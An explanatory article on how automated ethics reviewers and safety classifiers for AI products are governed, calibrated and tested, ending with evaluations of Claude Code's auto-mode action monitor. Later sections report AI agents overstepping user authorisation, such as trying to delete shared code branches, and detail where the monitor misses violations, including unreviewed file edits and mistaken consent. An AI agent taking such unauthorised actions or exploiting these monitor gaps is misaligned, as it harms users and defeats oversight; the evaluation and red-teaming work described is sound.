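# Who checks the automated ethics reviewer in an AI product

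## What an automated ethics reviewer is and who is responsible for it

An automated ethics reviewer is a model or classifier that applies a written policy to an AI product's answers, an AI agent's actions, or proposals for new products. It passes each case, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Companies use such reviewers mainly because of volume, since a chatbot with millions of users produces far more answers than any staff could read. The word "ethics" is used loosely, as the policy may cover violence, self-harm, privacy, unfair treatment or ordinary legal duties. A violation is any case that the policy, correctly applied, would not allow.

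An automated ethics reviewer can take two technical forms, which a company repairs in different ways. For a traditional classifier, developers label thousands of examples under the policy and train a model on them. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes. The newer form takes the policy as an input each time. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that receives a policy and a piece of content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, so a policy team can edit the text and test the effect immediately. This model is slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI combines the two forms. Small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning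 model examines only that.

### Three common jobs

The most familiar job of an automated ethics reviewer is screening a chatbot's answers. The product's software checks the reviewer's result before the user sees an answer, as OpenAI advises developers to do. Suppose the chatbot serves teenagers. An example policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* allows an answer that explains why a viral medication challenge is dangerous, but not one that urges the reader to try it. A filter that only looked for the name of the challenge would treat both answers the same.

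A reviewer can also approve the actions of an agent, a program in which a model carries out steps such as clicking or running commands. Google added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to Chrome's browsing agent to check each action before it reaches the browser. If the user asked for a price comparison and the agent proposes to place an order, the critic should reject the step. According to Google Cloud, the critic analyses only the metadata of the proposed action. A comparable classifier now runs by default on several plans of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

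Assessing a proposed feature before launch is slower than checking a single answer. A product team might want its companion chatbot to remember what users tell it about their health. The team describes the change, and the automated reviewer compares the description with the privacy policy. It then sends the case to a privacy specialist because the policy requires a person to decide cases involving health data. Meta uses automated risk review for part of this work. A wrong verdict on a feature affects everyone who uses it, rather than the one user affected by a wrong verdict on a single answer.

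### One case through the parts

A developer's undated forum post, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, shows how the parts of a reviewer fit together. A customer wrote in Portuguese that the time clock had not registered some employees who clocked in that day. OpenAI's moderation model flagged the message and scored it 35.6% for violence. The developer suspected that the cause was the Portuguese verb, which means both "to clock in" and "to beat". This message came from a customer, but a reviewer of chatbot answers has the same parts.

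The written policy was probably sound, since no sensible definition of violence covers a faulty time clock. The error arose in the model, which gave a harmless sentence a high score. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold, the value at which the software treats a case as a violation.

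The developer responded by ignoring the flag and blocking only messages that scored above 50%. The time-clock message then passes, but so would a real threat that scored 45%. Under the default settings that Mozilla.ai documents in *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, content fails if OpenAI flags it or if any score exceeds 0.5, so the flagged time-clock message would still fail there, even though the threshold is the same.

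*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, calls the choice of threshold an accountability decision as well as a technical one. In its worked example, software compares a clinical answer with a body of medical guidelines and finds support for three of the answer's four claims, a score of 0.75. The deployment requires 0.85, so the answer goes to review. With a threshold of 0.7, the answer would have reached the user, so the paper recommends recording the justification for the threshold.

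Developers also choose what happens after a score crosses the threshold. OpenAI lets them decide how, if at all, to use its model's conclusions. Its *Moderation* documentation suggests using the overall flag for a first decision, then the categories and scores for logging, routing and human-review queues. A developer could have sent the message that scored 35.6% to a Portuguese speaker instead of blocking it. A log lets people find such cases later, and OpenAI's policy-reading model can supply rule numbers, a confidence level and a short rationale for the log. An appeal lets the affected person ask a human to look at the decision again. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes appeals as remedial oversight because they correct a decision the system has already made.

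Any of these parts can fail while the others work. The owners below are one workable allocation; titles differ between companies.

| Part | A failure of this part alone | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The rule forbids every mention of injury and so catches first-aid advice | Policy team |
| Model | An ambiguous verb produces a high violence score | Supplier or training team |
| Score | After an update, 0.5 no longer means what it meant | Evaluation team |
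| Threshold | The cut-off still has the value chosen for another product | Owner of the reviewer |
| Resulting action | The software blocks a case that it should have escalated | Product engineers |
| Log | The record holds the verdict but not the policy version | Operations team |
| Appeal | The complaint goes back to the same model | Human appeals team |

In the time-clock case, these parts belonged to two companies. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish providers, who supply a model, from integrators, who build software around it, deployers, who set policy and place the system in a workflow, and overseers. OpenAI was the provider of the moderation model, and the developer was both integrator and deployer. A company that rents its reviewer cannot retrain it, but it still controls the threshold, the action, the log and the appeal, so it cannot reasonably blame the supplier for those. It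 also needs one named owner for the whole reviewer, because seven people can each do their part correctly and still produce a bad result.

### The two errors and prevalence

A reviewer's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of violations that it lets through. Its wrongful-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks. With the same model, moving the blocking threshold to reduce one rate usually raises the other.

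The share of a reviewer's blocks that are mistakes depends on both error rates and on prevalence, the share of all cases that are violations. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer has a miss rate of 10% and a wrongful-block rate of 2%, and checks 10,000 answers of which 1% are violations. It catches 90 of the 100 violations but also blocks 198 of the 9,900 acceptable answers, so more than two thirds of its blocks are wrong. If prevalence is 10%, the same reviewer blocks 900 violations and 180 acceptable answers, so only one block in six is wrong. A company that moves a reviewer from a product with many violations to one with few should therefore expect more complaints per block, even if both error rates stay the same.

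### People in, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must decide on an individual case before it proceeds. A human on the loop watches the system's overall behaviour and can intervene, but cases proceed without waiting for them. The health-data feature above has a human in the loop if the specialist must approve it. A safety team that watches a chatbot's daily block rate is on the loop.

Manheim and Homewood add a human *above* the loop, often called "over" it. Their examples are tiered escalation, in which the person takes the cases that the rules send up, and adaptive autonomy, in which the person adjusts how much the system may decide alone. They also describe a human *after* the loop, who examines past decisions. Escalation connects these positions. Chrome's agent returns control to the user after repeated rejections, 9to5Google reports. Claude Code's auto mode returns control after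 three denials in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Each arrangement works only under certain conditions. According to Manheim and Homewood, a person in the loop who is there to approve a predetermined result gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight. A person on the loop needs enough time to understand a problem and react before the harm occurs. Review after the event helps most when someone can still reverse the decision. A company can restore a wrongly deleted post, but it cannot recall private data that an agent has sent to a stranger. Manheim and Homewood therefore want organisations to document, for each risk, who is involved, what makes the method feasible and how it can fail.

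### Those who run, challenge and audit the reviewer

The people around a reviewer need supervision too, and many industries organise it with the "three lines of defence" model. The current version comes from the IIA, the Institute of Internal Auditors. It dropped the word "defence" to remove connotations of controlling and avoiding risk, as the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020) notes, though the old name persists. The model separates three roles:

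- **Running the control (first line).** The product team delivers the product and manages its risks. The owner of the reviewer belongs here too, since that person keeps the policy, threshold and log in working order.
- **Challenging it (second line).** The risk function supplies expertise, monitors the reviewer and disputes the owner's judgement where necessary, for example by asking why a miss rate of 10% is acceptable.
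- **Auditing it (third line).** Internal audit examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors as well as to management.

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the same division to AI service providers and calls for audit committees to check whether it works in practice.

Which line of defense a person belongs to depends on their work, whatever their department. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives the example of a legal team, which belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance and to the second if it only advises. By the same logic, a risk officer who sets the reviewer's threshold is running the control, so someone else has to challenge it. The IIA warns that the risk function is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines, because its advice forms part of management's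 decisions. Internal audit stays independent by making no such decisions and by refusing to give assurance on work it was recently responsible for. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* states that where auditors have taken on management tasks, assurance on those tasks must come from elsewhere, so an auditor who helped write the reviewer's policy cannot audit that policy.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence for it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The better evidence concerns only internal audit, and even there, one study he cites relies on a sample of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals and on managers' perceptions of how far risk had declined. In 2022 he saw no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the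 model.

Critics he reviews argue that several layers of responsibility can leave nobody responsible, and that staff in the risk function may not realise they see only what the product side chooses to show them. The second objection applies to an automated reviewer. If the owner sends the risk function only a monthly summary of blocked cases, nobody there will learn about violations the reviewer missed. The risk function needs its own access to the log, including the cases the reviewer let through.

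### Four bodies that people call "the board"

A decision about a release or a safeguard may pass through several groups above the staff who do the daily work. Employees often call any of these groups "the board", although their powers differ greatly.

A management review group consists of employees who assess a release or safeguard and advise the executive who decides on it. It may include the best-informed people in the company, but it is part of management, and the executive can overrule it.

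The board of directors, the company's highest governing body, sets how much risk the company will accept, oversees management and can replace the chief executive. A safety committee is a smaller group of directors that oversees safety decisions for the board. It can stop a release only if the full board has given it that authority. Directors who are not executives work part-time and rely heavily on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company. Internal audit is meant to be that ally. In the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor and meets with that person without management present.

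An ethics board is harder to classify. The rules that created it determine whether it consists of outsiders, employees or both, and whether it advises or decides. Schuett's examples are Microsoft's Aether Committee and Facebook's Oversight Board. He suggests that such a body could do third-line work alongside internal audit if it were independent of management but still part of the organisation. An ethics board that only advises does not change who makes the decision, however eminent its members. When a company announces that "the board" approved a product, it helps to know which body met, whether it could have refused, and who could have overruled a refusal.

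### A verdict that someone must be able to change

All these people supervise a reviewer whose verdicts are often wrong. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the larger version of its policy-reading model has an F1 score of 82.9% on one moderation test and 79.3% on another. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are real violations and the share of violations that the model flags. Very different reviewers can score near 80%. One could miss 5% of violations while about 31% of its flags are wrong, and another could miss about 31% of violations while 5% of its flags are wrong.

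The errors are also discovered in different ways. The developer in the time-clock case learned of the mistake because a harmless message visibly failed. A missed violation looks like any other approved case, and the user who received it may have no reason to complain. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as a condition of all oversight. To detect missed violations, a person has to check the approved cases. That person also needs the authority to reverse the verdict and have the faulty part changed. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that the literature regularly calls for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

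## Writing the reviewer's rules and dividing decisions between it and people

The policy itself may be wrong, and a person who can overrule the reviewer has little reason to do so when the reviewer has applied it correctly. Error rates do not reveal this problem, because a harmful answer that the policy permits counts as a correct pass. A reviewer could let through thousands of such answers with a miss rate of zero. Supervision therefore has to start with the rules and the people who approve them.

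### A rulebook that permitted the harm

A Reuters report from August 2025, republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The standards defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. They allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people and, with a disclaimer, to make up false claims about a living person. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

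According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Most companies would regard approval by all of them as a strong control. Reuters did not establish how closely each of them had read the text, so they may have overlooked the passages or accepted them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and said that company policy prohibits content that sexualises children. On his account, Meta's working document allowed conduct that its general policy prohibited.

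For a reviewer, the working document matters more. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz said that contractors consulted the standards when judging answers and that Meta used the standards to train the model. Neither he nor Reuters reported that an automated reviewer applied them. A classifier trained on the contractors' labels would have learned to approve romantic messages to children, and a model given the policy to read would have had instructions that permitted them.

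Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to release the new version. Later guidelines for contractors, which Business Insider obtained, are stricter. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, they bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. The chatbot may still discuss abuse but not enable or encourage it, a distinction that a reviewer can apply. Rewording the rules cannot fix the inconsistent enforcement that Stone also acknowledged.

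The case suggests that a bad rule is easier to spot in a policy's examples of *acceptable* cases than in its general principles, which tend to sound sensible. A company should ask people who neither wrote nor approved the policy to read those examples. It should also review its rules for users' posts before applying them to its own chatbot. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. Horwitz was confident that Meta would forbid a human user from sending a child the messages that its standards allowed a chatbot to send.

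A company also needs a history of the rules. When Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, he demanded every version of the standards and said he intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had applied (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). The reviewer's owner needs the same information because without it nobody can tell which past verdicts rested on a rule the company has since withdrawn.

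### Who decides that a case is low-risk

Even with sound rules, a company must choose which cases the reviewer may settle alone. Meta has faced this choice in assessing new products and features. Until recently, human assessors did almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews, and an update could not reach billions of users without the assessors' approval.

In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Allyn and Bond (2025) wrote that Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents. A product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether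 to ask for a human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. The documents, however, showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and said that AI was not making risk decisions. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the first areas were privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He said that people write rules in advance, for example on data deletion, that software applies them, and that a person handles issues that the software flags or no rule covers.

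The two accounts are largely compatible. Even if people write every rule, the software must decide which rules apply to a project, and it relies on a description written by the team that wants to launch the project. The companion chatbot that remembers health details, for example, should go to a privacy specialist. But if the team writes only that the chatbot "remembers personal details", the reviewer may find no health data, treat the feature as low-risk and return an instant decision.

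Critics inside and outside Meta worry about this step. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have incentives to prioritize other things. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger had seen some earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation because people can only do so much in a given time, but she also wanted human checks. None of them gave figures on how many risks the old process had missed, so their evidence does not show that the new one is worse. Meta said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assesses, but NPR reported no results from those audits.

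In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the advocacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) object to automated risk assessment altogether. They argue that a model repeats past patterns, so it would approve whatever Meta approved before and could not identify a new risk. The claim that it could not identify a new risk is too strong, because they infer it from how models learn and do not test it. They also assume that the model learns from old approvals, whereas Sherman describes rules written by people.

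Past decisions can still carry forward through the rules. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, senior experts decide on new products that the existing requirements may not cover, and Meta then turns those decisions into requirements. If the experts are too lenient with one companion chatbot, the requirement will be too lenient for later ones, which no expert has to review. A company that works this way should set a date for someone to reconsider each new requirement.

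Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer gave the company's own account of the programme in March 2026. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that software fills in documents, finds relevant requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. AI does a first pass "in most cases". Experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel or high-impact matters, and manual processes are the fallback.

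Protti reports better outcomes but gives no error rates and no current split between software and people. Meta says it reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If the 90% in the 2025 plan applied to all of these, software would decide about 1,620 and people about 180. Protti also doesn't say whether experts check every first pass before launch or only a sample afterwards. A person is in the loop only in the first case, because checks after launch can only find mistakes that users may already have encountered.

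The team that benefits from a "low-risk" label should not award it. The risk function can define the label with three factual questions: whether minors can use the feature, whether it handles health data, and whether it is unlike anything the company has launched before. A "yes" to any of them sends the case to a person. The product team still supplies the answers, so the risk function should have someone check a random sample of them against the finished features. The sample must include cases labeled low-risk, since nobody else will look at those again.

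### Comparing the cost of passing, blocking and human review

A case can be risky because a violation is likely or because a violation would do great harm. A simple rule that combines the two is to estimate the probability *p* that the case is a violation, calculate the expected loss from each option, and choose the option with the lowest. The rule requires a loss value for a missed violation (*M*), a wrongful block (*B*) and a human review (*H*). It also requires the human reviewer's miss rate (*m*) and wrongful-block rate (*w*), because people make both errors too.

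- **Pass:** *pM*
- **Block:** (1 − *p*)*B*
- **Human review:** *H* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*wB*

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed violation counts as a loss of 1,000, a wrongful block as 10 and a human review as 2. The human reviewer misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable cases. If *p* is the probability that a case is a violation, the expected loss is 1,000*p* from passing it and 10 − 10*p* from blocking it. The expected loss from human review is 2 + 200*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2.5 + 199.5*p*.

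Human review has a lower expected loss than passing a case when 1,000*p* is greater than 2.5 + 199.5*p*, which is true when *p* is above about 0.3%. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when 2.5 + 199.5*p* is less than 10 − 10*p*, which is true when *p* is below about 3.6%. So the software should pass cases below 0.3%, block cases above 3.6% and send the rest to a person.

| Probability of a violation | Pass | Block | Review, person misses 20% | Review, person misses 86% |
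|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 9.99 | 2.70 | 3.36 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 9.90 | 4.50 | 11.10 |
| 10% | 100.00 | 9.00 | 22.45 | 88.45 |

Blocking a case that is 95% likely to be acceptable makes sense because missing a violation is a hundred times as bad as wrongly blocking an acceptable case. Without human reviewers, the company would do best to block every case with more than about a 1% chance of being a violation. The reviewers catch some violations in cases between 0.3% and 1%, which the software would have passed, and approve acceptable cases between 1% and 3.6%, which it would have blocked.

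This benefit disappears if the person misses too many violations. With a miss rate of 86%, human review costs 2.5 + 859.5*p*. It beats passing only when *p* is above about 1.8% and beats blocking only when *p* is below about 0.9%, so it is never the cheapest option. In this example, human review stops being worthwhile at a miss rate of about 75%. Beyond that, the company pays for a reviewer and gets a worse result than the software would give alone. The company therefore has to measure how many violations its own staff catch before it can know which cases to send them.

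The right decision depends on the costs as well as the probability. If a missed violation costs 10,000 and everything else stays the same, the range for human review moves down to between 0.03% and 0.37%. A case with a 1% probability, which previously went to a person, should now be blocked without review. A single threshold for all subjects therefore makes little sense, because a reviewer that handles both insults and encouragement of self-harm needs a different range for each. If a long queue raises the cost of a review from 2 to more than about 7.4, human review is again never the lowest-cost option.

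The choice of these numbers can hide a conflict of interest. A product team that counts only fines and lost customers will set the cost of a miss too low, because users bear much of the harm. The risk team should therefore challenge the costs as well as the error rates. Some cases should also be kept out of the calculation, because the law may require a person to be involved even when the result favours the software.

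### Escalation by calibrated confidence

The cost rule works only if *p* is calibrated. For example, about one in a hundred of the cases to which the model gives a 1% probability should be violations. Many models are not calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked models to judge which of two chatbot answers or summaries people would prefer, and found that the models' usual confidence scores overestimated how often they agreed with people.

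Their remedy is to let the model keep only those verdicts on which it has earned trust. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a sample of cases, called the calibration set. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. The model judges the same cases and gives each verdict a confidence score.
3. Starting from a very high confidence threshold and moving down, a program counts how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold. It then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in a small sample.
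4. The program keeps the lowest threshold reached before that bound exceeds the limit that the user has set. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge.

Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement and 200 cases lie above some threshold. If the model disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed rate is 6% and the 90% upper confidence bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 15, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper bound is about 10.5%, so the program must stop at a stricter threshold.

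Jung and colleagues get better confidence scores by showing the model several sets of example judgements, as if it were several different annotators, and measuring how far its answers agree. On one data set, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to under 10. They then arranged three models from cheapest to most expensive. This arrangement was tested on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement with people. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials and settled 63% of cases. GPT-4 alone, judging every case, agreed with people about 78% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones might settle more cases, but the mathematics does not depend on the model.

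The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability (90% in these experiments), the model will agree with people on at least the target share of the cases it keeps. About one calibration set in ten may therefore give a threshold that is too lenient. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption, using answers from models absent from the calibration set, and agreement still met the target in more than 90% of trials. A new product, a new language or a rewritten policy could be a much larger change, so the reviewer's owner should recalibrate after any of them.

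"Agreement with people" is also a weaker standard than correctness. The method treats the majority label as the truth, so if the people labeling cases follow a bad rulebook, the model will count as trustworthy when it agrees with them. Contractors who faithfully applied Meta's 2025 standards would have produced such labels.

This method is also harder to apply to violations than to preferences because violations may be rare. If 1% of cases are violations, a reviewer that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time and catches nothing. The company should therefore set separate limits for passes and blocks. The limit for passes may have to be very low. In the cost example, software should pass a case only if the probability of a violation is below about 0.3%. Even if people found no violations among 500 passed cases, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.46%. Bringing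 it below 0.3% would take roughly 770 passed cases with no violations.

Jung and colleagues escalated cases to stronger models. A company that escalates to people instead should expect them to find the work hard. When several people judged the same conversations, an average of 90% backed the majority view on cases the models kept, compared with about 82% on cases the models declined. A person's error rate on ordinary cases may therefore be too low to use in the cost rule for escalated ones.

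### What the law requires at a minimum

European law sets some limits on how much a company may leave to the software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk AI systems, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without adequate checking.

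A human on the loop can be enough under Article 14, which does not generally require a person to decide each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the duties will cover systems already on the market only if their makers substantially modify them later.

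A reviewer that screens an ordinary chatbot's answers will usually fall outside these fields, but one that is part of a recruitment tool may fall inside them. In that case, a second model cannot satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Blocking one chatbot answer would rarely have such an effect, but closing the account through which somebody earns a living might.

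Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects where a contract makes them necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or the law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A nominal human signature offers the company little protection. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender drew strongly on it. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so companies should check the text in force.

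Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act covers appeals on online platforms, which are services that store users' material and spread it to the public. Platforms must let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, though small companies are largely exempt. Software may make the original decision, but the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The rule would not normally cover a private conversation with a chatbot, but it would cover an AI-generated picture that a user posts on a social network. If the model that removed the picture also decides the complaint without staff supervision, the network breaks the rule even if the model was right.

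## Measuring how often the reviewer is wrong

A successful complaint reveals one mistake, but a company has to know the reviewer's miss rate and wrongful-block rate to set thresholds and plan staffing. It can learn these rates only by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with people's. It should do this before launch on cases collected for the purpose, and after launch on the reviewer's own decisions.

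### Building a labelled test set

A test set is a collection of cases that people have labeled with the correct verdict. Acceptable cases are easy to collect because they make up almost all traffic. Violations are much harder to find. If 0.1% of cases are violations, people would have to label about a million random cases to find 1,000. Companies therefore take violations from incident records and user reports, or write their own. Incident records omit violations that nobody noticed, and invented cases are limited to what their writers thought of. The test team should record where each case came from and calculate a separate miss rate for each source.

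At least two people should label each case under the written policy, without seeing each other's labels or the reviewer's verdict. The percentage of cases they label the same way can make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people label 1,000 cases and each marks 100 as violations, with 70 cases marked by both. They agree on 94% of cases, but mostly because most cases are obviously acceptable. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance. Chance alone would give 82% agreement here, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

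The way a company counts disputed cases can greatly change the result. Suppose the reviewer blocks 65 of the 70 cases that both people marked as violations and 20 of the 60 that only one of them marked. If a case counts as a violation only when both people marked it, the reviewer misses 5 of 70, or 7%. If one mark is enough, it misses 45 of 130, or 35%. The company has to settle such disputes by a rule it chose beforehand, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume in their statistical method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Frequent disputes about one kind of case usually mean that the policy is unclear, and the policy team should then rewrite it before anyone measures the model.

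The next step is to divide the cases into a tuning set and a held-out set. The reviewer's owner uses the tuning set to choose the threshold and adjust the instructions. The held-out set is for the final measurement. An owner who tries twenty thresholds on the same few cases will find one that looks good partly by luck, which only a test on fresh cases can reveal. Near-identical cases must go into the same set, or the final test will mostly repeat the tuning.

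Someone outside the owner's team, for example in the risk function, should keep the held-out set. Once the owner has adjusted the reviewer in response to results on that set, it has become another tuning set and no longer works as an independent test. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, argue that evaluation data needs the same maintenance as production code. Somebody has to add new cases and remove those that the current policy no longer covers.

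### Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action it receives. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

Anthropic used three test sets. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not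 go.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongful block | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic cases | Miss | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks, but it also releases some violations that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but then mistaken something in the session for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

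The 17% comes from only 52 actions, with nine misses. Another 52 actions of the same kind could easily have produced six or twelve. The 95% Wilson confidence interval contains every true miss rate *r* for which the observed 17.3% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*, where the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/52).

- If *r* is 9.4%, the standard error is 4.0 points, and 9.4 + 1.96 × 4.0 is about 17.3.
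- If *r* is 29.7%, the standard error is 6.3 points, and 29.7 − 1.96 × 6.3 is also about 17.3.

The interval therefore runs from roughly 9% to 30%. With 200 violations and the same observed rate, it would run from about 12% to 23%, and with 1,000, from about 15% to 19%. To tell whether its reviewer misses a tenth or a quarter of violations, a company needs a sample of at least a few hundred violations.

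The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic chose the 52 test actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude violations that everyone overlooked. It also used these actions to tune the fast filter and to decide what information to give the model, so performance on new cases may be worse.

Anthropic was right to report the three sets separately. Pooling the 52 real actions with the 1,000 synthetic ones would have given a miss rate of about 6% and hidden the weaker result on real behaviour.

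### Retesting by an outside party

Anthropic later brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic violations into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set the reviewer had missed, along with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had never received.

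Anthropic reports that on this held-out set, the new version caught about half of the cases the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes cases Anthropic had seen while making its improvements, so the held-out result is better evidence. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out cases, the new one would miss about 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%).

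Anthropic warns that the 7% rate does not apply to real traffic, because Apollo designed the cases to find failures. The change between versions is more informative than either rate. Other companies can copy the procedure. The tester should report newly missed cases as well as newly caught ones, since the reviewer can improve on average while getting worse at catching one type of violation.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates but identifies questions that any test team has to settle before it can label cases. One is when a reviewer should step in. If an agent writes a harmful change and publishes it ten steps later, a reviewer that blocks only the publication has either missed the violation or stopped it in time, depending on the rule. Another is what counts as the user's authorisation, which also caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own 52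 cases.

### Why another test found 81% misses

An independent test of the same product found a much higher figure. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four routine software-operations tasks, such as cancelling a job or removing old files. The user's goal was clear, but the requests left open how many objects the agent could touch or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the violations (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

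Part of the gap comes from actions the reviewer never received. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect and undo them. In this test, 36.8% of the actions were such edits, and agents often used them when the expected command was unavailable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports 115 misses among 142 violations. Combined with the published rates, these counts imply that 51 of the violations were file edits, all of which passed. Of the other 91, the reviewer missed 64, or 70.3%.

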